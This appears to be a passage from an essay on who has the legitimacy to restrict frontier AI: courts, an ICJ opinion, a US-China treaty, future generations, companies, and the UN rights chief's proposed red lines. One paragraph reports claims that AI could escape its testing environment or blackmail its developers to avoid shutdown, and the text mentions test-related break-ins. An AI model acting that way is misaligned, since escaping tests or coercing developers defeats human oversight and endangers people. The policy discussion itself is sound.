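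The case for judges stepping in is strongest when the people who need protection have no other access to power. Chayes gave the examples of prisoners, patients in mental institutions and residents of ghettos. People who fear an AI catastrophe do have other access, since they include senators and the heads of AI companies. They can make their case in Congress, though they may be losing the argument there.

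A better argument for a court order is that delay can cause irreversible harm. If legislators are slow to regulate a polluting factory, they can usually clean up later, but they can't reverse human extinction. A short freeze would give them time to decide, and they could overrule it. Chayes pointed out that when judges apply a statute, the legislature has delegated power to them and can take it back. He thought few rulings would be urgent enough to make Congress intervene, but a freeze on five leading AI companies surely would be.

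Even so, the order would change who needs Congress to act. Supporters of a freeze need a new law today, but after an order its opponents would probably need one to lift it, which would usually take 60 votes in the Senate. A judge could reduce this problem by making the order expire after a few months, whereas an open-ended freeze would leave one judge's policy in place simply because Congress was deadlocked. San Francisco's trial judges do face elections, but only the city's voters take part.

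### Equal access for small states

The ICJ gives small countries an influence on AI that they rarely have elsewhere. Vanuatu, which led the campaign for the climate opinion, has roughly 300,000 people, but its vote on whether to request an opinion counts as much as the United States' vote. The judges must also explain their answer and may publish dissents, whereas a powerful government in treaty talks can refuse a proposal without giving a reason.

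However, giving each state one vote represents people unequally. Tuvalu, with about 10,000 inhabitants, has the same vote as India, with more than 1.4 billion. People who disagree with their own government can't present their case to the Court.

The more serious objection is that the judges would be making law for states that never agreed to it, which was much of the American complaint about the climate opinion. The usual defence is that the Court only explains existing law. But the duty to prevent cross-border harm developed largely in disputes over pollution. If the judges extended it to software as a general principle, a government that had always understood the duty as environmental could call the extension a new rule, and both positions would be reasonable.

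An advisory opinion needs less authority than a binding judgment. Buchanan and Keohane's definition of ruling includes trying to secure compliance by penalising disobedience, and the opinion itself imposes no penalty. Its force depends largely on how persuasive its reasoning is. The case for requiring less authority weakens when other courts treat the opinion as settling the law, as the law of the sea tribunal did over the Chagos Islands.

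### A bargain between two powers

Treaties seem to have the simplest claim to legitimacy, because each government agrees to be bound. Buchanan and Keohane think consent is not enough, because many governments are undemocratic and abuse their citizens' rights, and such a government has "no legitimacy to transfer" to an international institution. On this view, Xi Jinping's signature would give an AI treaty no moral authority over China's people, who can't vote him out. Buchanan and Keohane also reject requiring every state's consent, because that would give tyrannies a veto.

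Restricting the test to democracies only partly helps. Buchanan and Keohane presume that a global institution is illegitimate without the continuing consent of democracies that respect rights, but they don't consider that consent sufficient. Officials make many decisions with little control by voters, democracies tend to neglect foreigners, and a weak country may have no acceptable alternative to consenting. India or Brazil would face something like that last problem under the MIRI draft, because staying out would normally mean losing access to AI chips.

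The United States and China together have only about a fifth of the world's population. Falk and Strauss, in *On the Creation of a Global Peoples Assembly*, propose an elected world assembly. They argue that if governments need the consent of the governed, states can't claim to be bound only by rules they have accepted. Such an assembly would give people in Kenya a say and undermine an American or Chinese claim to stay outside a common limit. But Buchanan and Keohane see no prospect of a global democracy soon, because the world has no shared political community and many of the states that would have to form one are undemocratic.

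The exclusion matters more when the treaty directly imposes something on the people excluded. The United States can restrain OpenAI without wronging anyone in Kenya, since nobody there has a right to a better chatbot. But a treaty that denies Kenya chips or permits an attack on its data centers needs a much better justification. The Kenyans' exclusion is a reason to give them a voice in a treaty, but it doesn't show that having no treaty would be fairer, since they would also share the danger if the two powers signed nothing.

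Buchanan and Keohane suggest judging an institution partly by its conduct. It should not persist in violating basic human rights, it should bring benefits that no feasible alternative would clearly exceed, and it should live up to its own procedures and goals. None of these conditions is absolute, but meeting more of them strengthens an institution's claim to legitimacy. By this standard, a two-power treaty that reduced the risk of catastrophe could be legitimate even though the Chinese government's consent added no moral authority.

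But they also want outsiders to have enough information to challenge what an institution is doing and whom it answers to. The World Bank, for example, has been highly accountable to its largest donors, but that has done little for the people its policies affected. An AI treaty would face a similar problem if American and Chinese inspectors reported only to their two governments. Some secrecy would be unavoidable, because a full report could reveal how to build a dangerous model. The treaty body could still publish how many sites it had inspected, what violations it had found and why it had changed a threshold.

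### People who are not yet born

Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, wrote to governments and AI companies in September 2026 that coming changes would affect "generations of humanity to come", according to the Jamaica Observer's *UN calls for ‘urgent action’ to rein in AI* (2026). Those generations can't vote, sign a treaty or go to court, so none of the forums can claim their consent.

Courts have occasionally let someone speak for future people. In 1993 the Supreme Court of the Philippines allowed a group of children to challenge logging licences on behalf of themselves and generations yet unborn. A judge in an AI case could appoint a guardian to do the same, but it isn't obvious what the guardian should ask for. Future people have an interest in humanity's survival and in the medicines that advanced AI might produce, and they would also have to live with the inspections that a long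 halt requires.

The guardian could at least favor decisions that later people can change. This supports caution now, because a later generation can lift a training cap but can't undo an extinction. It also counts against rules that make a halt hard to end, such as the American and Chinese vetoes in the MIRI draft.

### Companies and researchers who want to decide for themselves

A company can stop training a model without anyone's permission, but it needs a stronger justification to claim the right to decide how far to go. Its engineers usually know the model best and are likely to notice a danger first, and the company has commercial reasons to avoid accidents. But the engineers' expertise at most lets them estimate how likely an accident is, and doesn't qualify them to decide whether other people should have to accept that risk. The threat of damages would also do little to deter a company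 from risking a catastrophe that would cost far more than the company is worth.

Türk made much the same objection in November. According to The Straits Times' *AI being run in a ‘mediaeval’ way*, he said five technology companies owned more than 70% of the world's AI computing capacity and faced "virtually no checks". When people discuss the chance that AI will cause civilisation to collapse, he said, they should ask "who decides what chances we take?" He somewhat overstated the lack of checks, since the EU and California already impose duties on these companies, but neither has decided how much risk is acceptable.

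Some opponents of a halt go further and say that nobody has the right to restrict AI research yet, because the evidence of danger is too uncertain. They can point out that free inquiry has brought enormous benefits and that many past fears about technology proved wrong. A ban can also prevent researchers from showing that it was unnecessary. This is a serious problem for a halt meant to last until AI is safe, because safety researchers may need to study capable models to find out whether it is.

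However, societies restrict some research before anyone has proved harm. Medical researchers generally need approval to experiment on people. In 1974 leading biologists called for a pause on some gene-splicing experiments, and two years later the National Institutes of Health issued rules for the scientists it funded. The agency relaxed the rules as experience showed that most of the work was safer than feared. Türk's own comparison was with milk, which goes through several stages of testing before it reaches a shop. That is a good argument for testing AI products but a weaker one for limiting research, because food safety rules mainly govern what people may sell.

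The objection is strongest against a ban on publishing ideas, which the MIRI draft includes. It is weaker against limits on enormous training runs, or on tests like the one that ended in the Hugging Face break-in, because such runs and tests can directly harm people who never agreed to take part. Uncertain evidence can justify a narrow limit that regulators review often, but stopping the whole field for decades would require much better evidence.

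### Türk's red lines

In a speech to the UN Human Rights Council on 7 September 2026, Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, called for "cast-iron guarantees" of AI's safety (Farge, 2026, *UN rights chief warns AI could pose existential threat*). At a minimum, he wanted the countries that host AI and those in its supply chains to agree on common red lines. He also asked for independent verification and closer cooperation on security within the industry (UN Geneva, *UN High Commissioner for Human Rights Volker Türk’s Global Update*).

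The UN rights chief indicated where one of the red lines might go, though he did not draft them. CNA's *AI could pose ‘existential’ risk to humanity, UN rights chief warns* reports him as saying that AI is "too powerful" if it escapes its testing environment or blackmails its developers to avoid being turned off. Since such behaviour may appear only after training, a limit of this kind would work better as a rule for stopping tests or withholding a release than as a cap on training.

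Türk can't make law, and his claim to be heard rests mostly on the protection of rights. But not all human rights support a halt. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights protects life but also gives everyone a right to share in the benefits of science. Türk's political support is also uneven. He won a second term in July despite opposition from the United States and Russia, and the Trump administration had stopped taking part in the Council a year earlier.

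Türk's proposal also shows how hard it is to combine fairness with effectiveness. He complains that a handful of men control AI, yet he wants to begin with a small group of countries. Besides the United States and China, it would presumably include the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan, which supply essential equipment or parts. Starting with these countries makes sense because they could enforce a red line, but they would be making the decision for most of humanity.

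### Whom the public trusts

Surveys give some evidence about whose decision people would accept, though they can't show who has the right to decide. In a survey published in 2025, the Pew Research Center asked people in 25 countries, including more than 28,000 outside the United States, how much they trusted different governments to regulate the use of AI effectively. In the median country, 55% trusted their own government, 53% trusted the European Union, 37% trusted the United States and 27% trusted China. An agreement between the United States and China would therefore start with little public confidence in much of the world.

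Americans also have doubts about their own institutions. Of the 5,410 American adults Pew surveyed in August 2024, 58% worried more that the government would not go far enough in regulating AI, and 21% worried more that it would go too far. But 62% had little or no confidence that the government would regulate AI effectively, and 59% had little or no confidence that companies would develop and use it responsibly. Both surveys predate the break-ins of 2026, and neither included a question on whether people would prefer a judge, an expert panel or a treaty.
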